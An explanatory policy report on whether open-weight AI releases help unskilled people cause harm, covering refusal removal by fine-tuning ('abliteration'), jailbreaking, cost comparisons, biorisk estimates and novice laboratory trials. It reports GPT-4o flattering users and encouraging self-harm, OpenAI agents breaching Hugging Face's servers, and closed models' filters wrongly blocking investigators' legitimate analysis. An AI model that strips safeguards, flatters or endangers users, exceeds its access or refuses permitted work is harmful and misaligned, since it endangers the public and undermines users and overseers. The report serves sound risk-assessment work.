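# Misuse of released AI models by people who could not build their own

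## How released models are adapted, and by whom

Some AI developers publish their models for anyone to download. People use them to write software, run a private assistant or study how such systems work. A few want to defraud strangers, break into computer networks or make weapons, and a common argument in AI policy is that a release helps the least skilled of them most. Building a capable model takes a large organisation and a lot of money, but changing a finished one takes much less, so an amateur who could not have built a model can adapt one for a purpose its developer tried to prevent. The strength of this argument depends on what the download contains, what people can do to it, and what the amateur lacks.

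### Weights, open and closed

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of numbers, which Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* likens to dials. During training, an algorithm turns billions or trillions of these dials slightly until the model predicts text well. The final settings are the model's weights. They contain nearly everything the model gained from training, including French grammar, organic chemistry, the ability to write code, and the tendency to decline certain requests. The weights are a file, and anyone with that file and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

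The developer of a closed model keeps the model file and runs it for users. Anthropic's Claude is closed, so a user's text goes to a server run by Anthropic or a licensed host, which sends back an answer. With an open-weight model, the developer posts the file for anyone to download, run and change. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 this way in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (a parameter is roughly one weight). In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, compared a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control your dealings with it.

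"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, defines an open-source model as one whose essential components, which may include training data and code, are released on terms that let people freely use and modify it. Many open-weight releases leave out the data and the training code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. This hardly matters for misuse, because the weights are the part a person needs to repurpose a model (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025).

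### What the developer loses on release

Anthropic recently found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News, the company banned and reported the accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic could take these steps only because the model ran where it could see how people used it. A person who runs an open-weight model on their own machine has no account to ban, and the developer never learns what they asked.

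The developer also loses the ability to withdraw a flawed model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI could stop distributing the model, but people who had already downloaded it could keep their copies and share them.

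Developers retain some weaker means of control after release. They can publish a corrected version, but it only works if the people running the old version choose to install it, and someone who wants the flaw has no reason to. They can also forbid harmful uses in the licence. Özcan and colleagues doubt that this achieves much, because Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models and Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend that developers watch for modified versions on public sites and look for patterns of abuse on comparable closed services, but concede that neither restores the developer's ability to see what users do. Their concession is somewhat more credible because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases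 open-weight models itself.

### Refusal training and external filters

Most safeguards on a chatbot are either refusal training or external filters. In refusal training, the developer trains the model further before release, on examples or on people's ratings of its answers, until it declines requests for things like weapon designs. This changes the model's weights, so the refusal behavior is stored with everything else the model has learned. An external filter is a separate program that reads what the user sends, or what the model is about to return, and blocks anything that looks dangerous. It doesn't change the weights, and it works only while somebody keeps it running.

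On a closed service, the developer controls the filter and the weights, so the user can only try to get past them with prompts. On an open-weight model, the user is the operator. Casper and colleagues think it valuable for developers to ship a filter alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model can easily turn it off. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) extends the point to access rules, which have no effect once everybody has access. That leaves refusal training as the one safeguard built into the model file, but it is stored in the weights, which the new owner can change.

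Outsiders can also adapt some closed models, because several closed developers sell a fine-tuning service in which customers supply data and the company trains a private copy of its model on it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues used such a service to remove a closed model's protections. When the weights are public, removing protections costs far less and nobody can reverse it. A company that discovers abuse of its fine-tuning service can at least shut the customer out.

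Filters that an outsider controls can also obstruct honest users. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face's investigators tried to use advanced closed models to analyze the attack. CBS News reports that the models' safeguards wrongly flagged this work as an attack and blocked it, so the investigators turned to open-weight models. They needed a model that nobody else could block, and criminals want such models for the same reason.

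### The forms of adaptation

Adaptation is any change that makes an existing model serve a new purpose. The mildest form is writing new instructions, which the model processes before the user's request and which set its role, tone or task. Instructions do not change the weights, and their effect ends when the text is removed. People also use carefully worded instructions to get around a model's refusals, which is called jailbreaking. This works on both closed and open-weight models, but the developer of a closed model may notice the technique and patch it.

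A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, a memory and a loop in which to act. It extends what the system can do without changing the model's weights. A model in a scaffold can carry out a step that a bare chatbot could only describe, take in the result and try again. A scaffold can also supply documents during use, so that the model can work with facts missing from its training data. Writing a good scaffold takes real programming ability, and Tse and colleagues class the engineering of such agents as work for professional teams. Using a scaffold that someone else has written takes much less skill.

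Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on a small set of chosen data. Most fine-tuning is harmless, as when a company teaches a model its product names or researchers improve its command of a language with few written sources. But it can also make a model better at a harmful task. Even ordinary training data sometimes weakens a model's refusals without the user intending it, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss the loss. Tse and colleagues associate lighter fine-tuning with a skilled developer who has a single machine and publicly available tools, and heavier fine-tuning, which retrains the whole model, with professional teams.

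Refusal removal is a change to a model's weights intended to stop it from declining requests. The press calls one form of it "abliteration", from "ablation" and "obliteration". Removing refusals adds no knowledge, so a model that gave poor advice on chemistry before will still give poor advice afterwards, but will refuse less often. The change only gives users access to abilities the model already had from its original training. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that developers of safeguards meant to survive modification can therefore only hope to make removing them burdensome.

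The skill this work requires would be a serious barrier if each person had to do it alone, but people can use models that others have modified. Anyone who has modified a model can post the new file as easily as the developer posted the original, and thousands of text models with their safeguards deliberately disabled are already in circulation. A person who downloads one needs a suitable computer and has to install a program, but does not need to understand how the model was modified.

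People who use a hosted service do not even need a suitable computer. Kimi K3 is far too large for ordinary home equipment, but on July 27, 2026, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) noted that seven providers were already offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Most charged $3 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or a piece of one). A host can run a modified version just as well as the original. It can also keep logs, close accounts and apply filters, so it has some of the control that the developer gave up and can choose whether to use it. Moonshot's licence for K3 requires hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with the company if their revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. A small host below that threshold would not need the agreement to serve a model stripped of its safeguards.

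Tse and colleagues write that misuse of the largest open-weight models is mainly a matter for well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. They also observe that a capable team can strip a model of its safeguards and re-release it for ordinary users to run. These claims are compatible because a model's size limits who can modify it and who can run it at home, but not who can use the modified version once a capable party has chosen to share or host it. An amateur who wants to misuse a frontier-sized model therefore depends on someone else's skill and willingness, and willingness may be the scarcer of the two.

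### What building costs and what adapting costs

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry's computing and spending, estimates that training Grok 4, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $490 million. Epoch multiplied an estimated 246 million hours of computing on a single H100, a widely used AI chip, by a rental price of roughly $2 per hour. The number of hours is the weakest part of the estimate, because Epoch derived it largely from vague public statements by xAI.

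Even that sum covers only the training of the model that reached the public. Developers also spend money on earlier experiments, failed attempts and models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that roughly a tenth of this went to the final training of its released models. They found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers that had disclosed their accounts to list on the stock exchange. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D computing in a year, with 23% going to final training runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, with 12%. None of these figures includes salaries, and in an earlier study Epoch AI put research staff at 29 to 49% of the cost of developing a frontier model. Spending has risen steeply since.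 Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though much of that presumably goes to serving customers.

In November 2025, press reports gave a much lower training cost, $4.6 million, for Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot. The company's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, replied that the number was not official and that the true cost was hard to state because a major part of it was research and experiments, according to Yicai's *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*. The $4.6 million is best treated as a doubtful lower bound.

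The figure people quote most often for the cost of adapting a released model is $200. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* recounts that Lermen and colleagues spent less than that on computing to undo the refusal training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Grok 4 cost more than two million times as much. That ratio is striking but not very informative, because the experiment dates from 2023 and used a model with 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has forty times as many. The $200 also excludes the researchers' time and training.

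The conclusion would hold even if modifying a model of K3's size cost a thousand times as much, or $200,000. That would still be under 5% of the doubtful lower bound on the cost of Kimi K2 Thinking, and little more than a thousandth of what MiniMax, a modest developer by industry standards, spent on research computing in one year. Only the person who modifies the model pays this cost. Later users pay for a download, or pay a host a few dollars.

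### Three meanings of "low-skill"

Writers on misuse often call the people they worry about "low-skill" without saying which skill they mean. These people may know little about AI, or little about the field where the harm would happen, such as microbiology or network intrusion. Or they may lack money rather than skill.

Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers into four types: ordinary users, who rely on what others have published; skilled developers; professional teams; and well-resourced actors with the means of an AI company. The types are ranked by ability with AI, and money along with it, but not by knowledge of the target field. A microbiologist who has never installed a model would count as an ordinary user and rank below a skilled developer who has never worked with bacteria, although the microbiologist is much closer to being able to do biological harm.

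In the argument about released models, the low-skill actors who matter lack both the expertise to build a capable model and expertise in the field where they want to do harm. Most also have little money, but a wealthy amateur still counts. The first criterion excludes very few people, because almost nobody can build a capable model. Even most people who could fine-tune one on a single machine could not build one, so the category includes competent hobbyists as well as people who can only type into a chat window. The second criterion excludes more people. Someone without knowledge of the field cannot easily tell a sound answer from a confident mistake, and may not know what to ask next.

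Warnings about open weights often concern people who already have expertise or resources. Özcan and colleagues describe a broad consensus that future models will give significant help to motivated users with "average domain-specific expertise", but a person with average expertise in virology is not a novice. They also write, as Tse and colleagues do, that open releases lower the barrier for well-resourced actors. Both statements may well be right, but a finding that a model helps a trained biologist or a funded team does not establish that it helps a person without training or a team.

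## The argument that the least skilled gain most

The claim that a release helps unskilled people most rests on four premises:

1. Building a capable model takes rare skill and a great deal of money.
2. Adapting a finished model takes much less of either.
3. One skilled person's modification can serve any number of other people.
4. Unskilled people with harmful aims outnumber skilled people with harmful aims.

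The gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of removing its refusals supports the first two claims, and the modified models already in circulation support the third. The fourth is much harder to check, because people with harmful aims rarely identify themselves. The Effective Altruism Forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if they had the means, and that bioterrorism has been rare so far mostly because of technical limits. But it could also be rare because hardly anyone wants to commit it.

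Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The premises establish that many unskilled people with harmful aims will be able to use a capable model. The argument also needs the premise that using the model will make these people more likely to succeed, and by enough to matter. Most of the disagreement is about this missing premise.

### From borrowed scripts to borrowed models

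A version of the argument arose in computer security long before language models existed. "Script kiddie" is the field's mocking name for someone who breaks into computers with programs that more skilled people wrote. Writing such a program takes a detailed understanding of the software it attacks, but running it takes very little, so one author can equip thousands of users. Those users still depend on the author, because a script does only one job and stops working when somebody fixes the flaw it exploits, and users who don't understand it can't repair it.

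People have also made the argument about biology. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) quotes a 2003 article that expected home molecular laboratories soon, and a 2008 one that imagined a world where almost anyone of average intelligence could create new organisms in a garage. One of the "myths" it lists is that a community of such amateur biologists could supply bioterrorists with knowledge and equipment. Bioterrorism has stayed very rare. Anyone who makes the argument about AI therefore needs some reason to think that a model helps with the parts of the work that stopped amateurs before.

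Brundage, Avin and colleagues applied similar reasoning to AI in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which covered technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. They observed that a trained AI system can do some tasks faster or more cheaply than a person. Its owner can make it do more of them by adding computing power or making copies, and the software and research behind it spread quickly. They concluded that more people would be able to carry out familiar attacks, that attackers would carry them out more often, and that some targets would become worth attacking for the first time.

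In spear phishing, for example, the attacker researches a particular victim and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. Doing this well takes skilled labour, which limits how many people can do it and how many victims each can pursue. Brundage and colleagues argued that if software did the research and writing, more people could carry out such attacks, and an attacker might not even need to speak the victim's language.

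Brundage and colleagues expected automation to let people with little skill do things that had required a lot of it, such as hitting a distant target with a rifle that aims itself. But they expected capable attackers to benefit too, because someone who can already carry out an attack could use AI to carry out many more. Their reasoning supports the claim that AI helps attackers of all kinds, but it doesn't establish who gains most. They deduced this from the properties of the technology, since they knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI.

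### Three ways to gain most

A simple formula shows what the missing premise has to supply:

expected successes = number of actors × chance of an attempt × chance of success

"Expected" here means the average over many repetitions of the same situation. In an invented example, 100 skilled actors and 10,000 unskilled ones each make one attempt, and a newly available model improves everyone's chances of success.

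| | Skilled | Unskilled |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 100 | 10,000 |
| Chance of success before | 20% | 0.1% |
| Chance of success after | 30% | 2% |
| Expected successes before | 20 | 10 |
| Expected successes after | 30 | 200 |
| Proportional gain | 1.5 times | 20 times |
| Gain per person | 10 percentage points | 1.9 percentage points |
| Gain in total | 10 | 190 |

Unskilled actors gain most in proportion and in total, but each skilled actor gains about five times as much as each unskilled one. Even with the model, an unskilled actor is far less likely to succeed than a skilled actor was without it. So people who disagree about whether experts or amateurs benefit more from AI may still agree on every number in the table.

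The total number of expected successes matters most to the public, because it is closest to a count of victims. Proportional gains can mislead when the starting chance is tiny. If the unskilled actors' chance of success rose from one in a million to twenty in a million, that would again be a twentyfold gain, but all 10,000 of them together could expect only 0.2 successes.

The total gain is also sensitive to small changes in the assumed success rate. Suppose the model raises the unskilled actors' chance of success from 0.1% to only 0.15%. Their successes then rise from 10 to 15, a gain of 5, while the skilled still gain 10. The two gains are equal when the unskilled reach 0.2%, so the argument holds in this example only if the model more than doubles their chance of success. An experiment would need over 20,000 people in each group to reliably distinguish a 0.2% success rate from 0.1%, so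 researchers who test novices have to choose tasks at which novices succeed far more often, and then extrapolate from those tasks to a complete attack.

The chance of an attempt may change as well. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI can make people more willing to attack by making them harder to trace and putting more psychological distance between them and their victims. If fear of being caught had held back the unskilled actors in the example, a model that reduced that fear would increase the number of attempts even if they learned nothing from it.

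### Estimates for one kind of attack

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) puts estimates into a longer version of the formula. The report concerns attacks in which one person or a group of up to five makes a virus that causes an epidemic. It compares the present with a hypothetical future in which AI helps substantially with both the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody has added further safeguards. Righetti divided the people who could afford the equipment into three groups by education.

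| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Expected laboratory successes per 1,000 years | 9 → 18 | 6 → 132 | 2 → 40 |

The last row multiplies Righetti's central estimates. It leaves out the chance that the authorities stop the attacker and the chance that the virus fails to spread, which the full model includes. In the full model, the probability of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% a year to about 1%, with a 90% range of roughly 0.15% to 13% for the higher figure. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work, and their median estimates were a little lower, at 0.1% and 0.6%.

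On these numbers, the PhDs gain most per person, at 20 percentage points, while the graduates gain most in total and, narrowly, in proportion. The least educated group is by far the largest but does not gain most by any of these measures. Most science and engineering graduates know little virology, so they still count as low-skill actors, and the two less expert groups together gain much more in total than the PhDs. The estimates support the claim that people without expertise gain most in total, but not that the gain keeps growing as skill falls. People with some relevant training may be both numerous enough and close enough to success for help to make the largest difference.

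Righetti defined the future scenario as one in which 10 percentage points more graduates can make the virus. The estimates therefore show what would follow from such a gain, but cannot show that any existing model has this effect. The doubling of attempts is also a judgement. The report covers AI help in general, so it does not isolate what an open-weight release would add.

### The hardest step

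Most serious harms require someone to complete several steps, and failing at any one of them ruins the attempt. Suppose an amateur attempts a five-step task, with a 90% chance of completing each of four steps and a 5% chance of completing the fifth. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.9⁴ × 0.05, or about 3.3%. A model that made the four easy steps certain would raise this only to 5%. If it instead raised the chance of completing the hard step from 5% to 20%, the overall chance would be about 13%. A fraudster with perfectly written messages, for example, still has to collect the money without being traced. An impressive demonstration on the easy steps is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous a model is.

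*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a model to examine whether many weak actors or a few powerful ones pose the greater biological threat. In the model, an actor has to complete every step of an attack, and a more powerful actor has a better chance at each. According to the abstract, the likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, however, weak actors quickly overtake powerful ones as the likely source. If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one most limits who succeeds.

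A hypothetical example shows why the number of steps matters so much. Suppose 100 skilled actors each have a 90% chance of completing each step, and 10,000 unskilled actors each have a 50% chance. If the task has ten steps, about 35 skilled and 10 unskilled actors succeed. If it has five, about 59 skilled and 312 unskilled actors succeed, even though nobody's skill has changed. Each step removed would have stopped half of the remaining unskilled actors but only a tenth of the remaining skilled ones. A model that takes over whole steps could have the same effect.

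Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, takes the objection further. Montague argues that finding out how a new biological agent meant to spread around the world would behave outside a laboratory is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the steps before it. On this argument, the information has to come from the real world, so neither AI nor better biotechnology would remove the difficulty, and amateurs would fail however much help they had with the other steps. Montague attributes to Sandberg and Nelson the view that amateurs account for most of the danger, and presents the argument as overturning it. But Sandberg and Nelson state nearly the opposite view in their abstract, so the two papers are closer than Montague suggests.

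Montague's argument applies only to new agents with global consequences. Righetti considered known viruses, and reports that many of the experts interviewed did not think any single technical step would block every attempt. They described several imperfect barriers, each of which stops some people. The disagreement is hard to settle because there are few attacks to learn from, and Montague offers the model because empirical data are missing.

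The objection is also weaker for amateurs because it assumes that the easy steps are easy for them. Suppose an amateur has only a 50% chance at each of the four easier steps, and still 5% at the hard one. The overall chance is then about 0.3%, and perfecting the four easier steps raises it to 5%, a sixteenfold gain. If 10,000 people each try once, the expected number of successes rises from about 31 to 500. The hard step still caps each person's chance at 5%, but the total can be large when many people try.

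### Other objections

Much of what a model can explain about dangerous subjects is already public. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that open language models can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but that the same information is on the internet. They cite two studies from early 2024 which found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. The usual reply is that people who can find information may still be unable to use it. An expert knows which paper to look for and notices what it leaves out, while an amateur may not know what to search for. A model can help the amateur by gathering scattered material, explaining it at the reader's level and answering follow-up questions. This reply is plausible,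 and if it is right, amateurs with a model should do better than amateurs with a search engine. Early results went against this, but they came from models that are now far out of date.

A related objection is that some skills cannot be learned from text. Righetti writes that the laboratory work behind a biological attack depends heavily on practice and mentorship. Righetti also estimates that, of those willing to spend a month on such a project, about a third would persist for three months and only 8% for a year. An AI system that helped the most persistent amateurs would therefore add few successes unless it also helped those who would otherwise quit after a few months. Righetti speculates that future systems could watch a person work through a camera and correct mistakes as they happen, which would weaken the objection without removing it. The objection has little force for fraud, network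 intrusion or fake images, where most of the work takes place on a computer. If amateurs do gain most, the gain should appear in those areas before it does in laboratories.

Experts may also use the tools better, because they ask more precise questions and catch mistakes that an amateur would act on. The invented example already allows for this, since each skilled actor gains more than each unskilled one and the unskilled still gain more in total. But it assumes that each actor makes only one attempt. If the model let every skilled actor make ten attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, the skilled would achieve 300 successes, compared with 200 for the unskilled. Brundage and colleagues expected this sort of increase in the rate of attacks. Amateurs could also automate their attempts with a scaffold somebody else has written, but they would struggle to fix it when it broke. However, people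 who already succeed most of the time have little room to improve. Righetti concentrated on lone attackers partly because they are among the least able today, so AI could make more difference to them.

Counting successes treats every success as equally bad, but unskilled attackers may do less damage with each one. In the example, the unskilled gain 190 successes and the skilled gain 10, so the skilled add more harm if each of their successes does more than 19 times as much damage. That is easy to believe for network intrusion, where an expert might disable a hospital and an amateur might deface a website. It is harder to believe for anything that spreads by itself, because the damage depends little on who released it. Righetti assumes the same death toll for all three groups, with a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths if an epidemic takes off.

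The last common objection is that closed models can be misused too. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed releases are safe, since safeguards on closed models also fail. Even when monitoring works, the developer often cannot tell whether a request to find flaws in a piece of software comes from the people who maintain it or from someone who plans to attack it. Still, the developer of a closed model can close an account and repair a safeguard. Those measures probably deter amateurs more than experts, because getting past a working filter takes some ingenuity, or at least up-to-date instructions from someone who has it. If so, the difference between a closed and an open release is largest for the least skilled people, which is perhaps the best reason to connect the argument to open weights in particular.

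### Measuring what a release adds

Several of these objections come down to the choice of comparison. Kapoor and colleagues call the relevant quantity marginal risk: the additional harm from open models compared with closed models, older technology such as web search, or another reference point. They propose that anyone who claims a release is dangerous should go through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
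2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of the risk that open models add, given that starting point.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The baseline in the formula is the number of successes without the model, and evidence of marginal risk is evidence that the number of actors, the chance of an attempt or the chance of success has risen. Testing whether a model answers dangerous questions correctly is not enough, because it leaves out the person using the model and what that person could have done without it. A good test of the argument would give similar amateurs the same task with and without the model, and repeat the comparison with experts. It would also account for defences outside the model, such as a spam filter, which may block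 a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven published studies of misuse, on subjects from disinformation to voice-cloning scams, and found six of them incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may still be right, although it does not establish a marginal risk on its own.

They then worked through two cases themselves, one of which was the automated search for software flaws. They judged the marginal risk low because they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models, because attackers already had free tools, and because defenders could use the same models. They said this judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to advanced tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Models have become far better at this work since early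 2024, so it would be a mistake to cite the judgement without rechecking its assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues also found a considerable marginal risk in the other case, sexual images of real people made without their consent. Image-editing software had long made such pictures possible, and an earlier automated service had produced more than 100,000 of them by 2020. Open image models added the ability to fine-tune a model to depict a specific person. Once somebody shares the fine-tuned model, people without expertise can use it on a laptop or even a phone, much more easily than conventional editing software. The case closely fits all four premises and also meets the missing one, because the model does almost all of the work that used to require skill. But it has no laboratory stage and no single hard step where an amateur would get stuck, so it provides little evidence about harms that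 have both.

The result of a marginal-risk assessment depends heavily on the reference point. A new open-weight model may add a lot of risk compared with a search engine but almost none compared with an open-weight model released a month earlier. If each of ten successive releases raised the number of harmful successes by 5% over the previous one, every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, even though the total would have risen by 63%. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework also does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

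### What a more general model changes

Unlike a script kiddie's program or a fine-tuned image model, which each do one thing, a language model can write a message, translate it, explain an error and draft a plan. This versatility affects the argument in two ways.

A general model can help with more of the steps in a task, and the improvements multiply. Suppose an amateur has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of five steps. Help that raises one step to 60% increases the overall chance by a fifth, from 3.1% to 3.75%. The same help on all five raises it to 7.8%, two and a half times the original. Righetti likewise argues that removing several barriers to a biological attack at once can have a much larger effect than removing one. A general model is also more likely to offer some help with the hardest step, though it cannot supply materials, money or data that do not exist.

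A more general model can also be used for more kinds of harm. Brundage and colleagues wrote that AI is dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is", which makes it difficult to build a system that is useful only for good purposes. Removing the refusals from a general model usually removes them for many subjects at once. Someone who does this to get violent fiction may also produce a model that helps people with other aims commit fraud. As models become more general, a single skilled volunteer can therefore equip a wider range of people, most of whom the volunteer never had in mind.

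A model's generality also complicates the division into skilled and unskilled people, because almost everyone is unskilled at most things. In the earlier example, an amateur has a 50% chance at each of four steps and a 5% chance at a hard one. Suppose a specialist has a 50% chance at the hard step but is no better than an amateur at the rest. The specialist's overall chance is then about 3%. In the past, such a person might have needed accomplices for the other steps, who could refuse or go to the police. A model that perfects those four steps raises the specialist's overall chance to 50% and the amateur's to only 5%. Both chances rise sixteenfold, but the specialist gains roughly ten times as many percentage points. In this example, amateurs gain more in total only if there are more than about ten of them for each specialist.

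## Trials of what novices achieve with AI help

Researchers test whether AI models make amateurs more successful by recruiting people without training in a field and giving them all the same task. They randomly assign each person to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Random assignment should roughly balance talent and motivation between the two groups, so the models are the most likely explanation for any large difference in success.

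Researchers usually call this difference uplift, meaning how much better a person does with the model than with the other means available to them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main label because it implies an improvement, which the evidence does not always support. Uplift can be zero, or negative if a model misleads its users.

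RAND, an American research organisation, and OpenAI ran the biology studies from early 2024 that found no statistically significant advantage from AI help, meaning that chance could explain any advantage they saw. Participants wrote plans or gathered information but did no laboratory work.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, though half came from biological fields. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks included measuring out small amounts of liquid, growing cells,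 assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants had a goal and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or teacher, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The 77 people in the model group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, the Gemini 2.5 series and o3. These were closed models running without their external filters. The other 76 people could use search engines, watch videos, and read forums but not post in them. Nobody in either group could ask another person for help. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

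Researchers name a trial's primary endpoint, the one outcome on which they will judge it, in advance so that they can't pick a flattering one afterwards. Hong and colleagues chose completion of the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the model group and five in the internet group managed this. Both rates were far below what the researchers had assumed when they planned the trial, and below what a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted.

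| Completed all three central tasks | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Panel's forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

### How a null result fits with a positive estimate

The trial gives no good evidence that models hinder novices, since two more successes would have put the model group ahead, and only weak evidence that models have no effect. The ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The panel expected about a quarter of novices with models to succeed, which the result contradicts. It also expected a ratio of 2.25, which the result does not rule out because it lies inside the confidence interval.

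The trial is this uninformative because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. With the internet group's success rate of 6.6%, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to raise that chance to 80%.

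Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimate that AI help multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This means that, if the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. The range includes 1, which would mean no effect, and the estimated probability of a positive effect is 85.5%.

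The two results are compatible because they measure different outcomes and draw on different amounts of data. The primary endpoint counts people who finished all three central tasks, and only nine did. The pooled estimate averages over single tasks, many of which had far more successes. In the cell-growing task, for example, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The pooled estimate deserves less weight than a result planned in advance, but the partial results also favored the model group, which was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked and finished the cell-growing task about six days earlier on average.

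*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the research team's own summary from Active Site, states that the null result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". This is reasonable if "large" means at least a tripling of the odds, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, but too strong if "large" includes a doubling.

The estimates do not show small gains multiplying over several steps. The pooled estimate for the three central tasks together is a 1.32-fold gain, whereas a 1.42-fold gain on each of three independent tasks would nearly triple the chance of completing them all. The gains were probably too uneven to multiply in this way. Assembling DNA was much harder than the researchers expected, and it was the only task that the model group finished less often than the internet group.

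### Wrong advice and missing skill

The weak effect has two main explanations. Laboratory work may depend on tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice, or the models of mid-2025 may have given bad advice. Better models would fix the bad advice but would not necessarily make up for a lack of tacit knowledge.

Some of what Hong and colleagues observed supports the first explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because a video can show a technique that a chatbot can only describe. In the cell-growing task, people who used the models more did not do measurably better. But more than half of the internet group completed that task, which specialists had expected to be difficult because it depends on practice.

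The evidence for bad advice comes from the DNA task. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) describes how researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Before starting lab work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the correct materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 people used the right materials with a workable method in their last attempt, and 12 completed the task.

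The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56). Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that it could also be lower, because the people who chose wrongly might have been worse at the bench too. Even so, many participants failed before hands-on skill could matter, at a step where a good model should have helped. The researchers found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

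Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so society should not rely on inexperience for protection. They draw on about sixty years of combined laboratory experience among SecureBio scientists, which is relevant but not a controlled comparison. The cell-growing result gives their argument some support, but the very low completion rate for the full sequence of tasks counts against it, at least for anything as complicated as making a virus from its genetic sequence.

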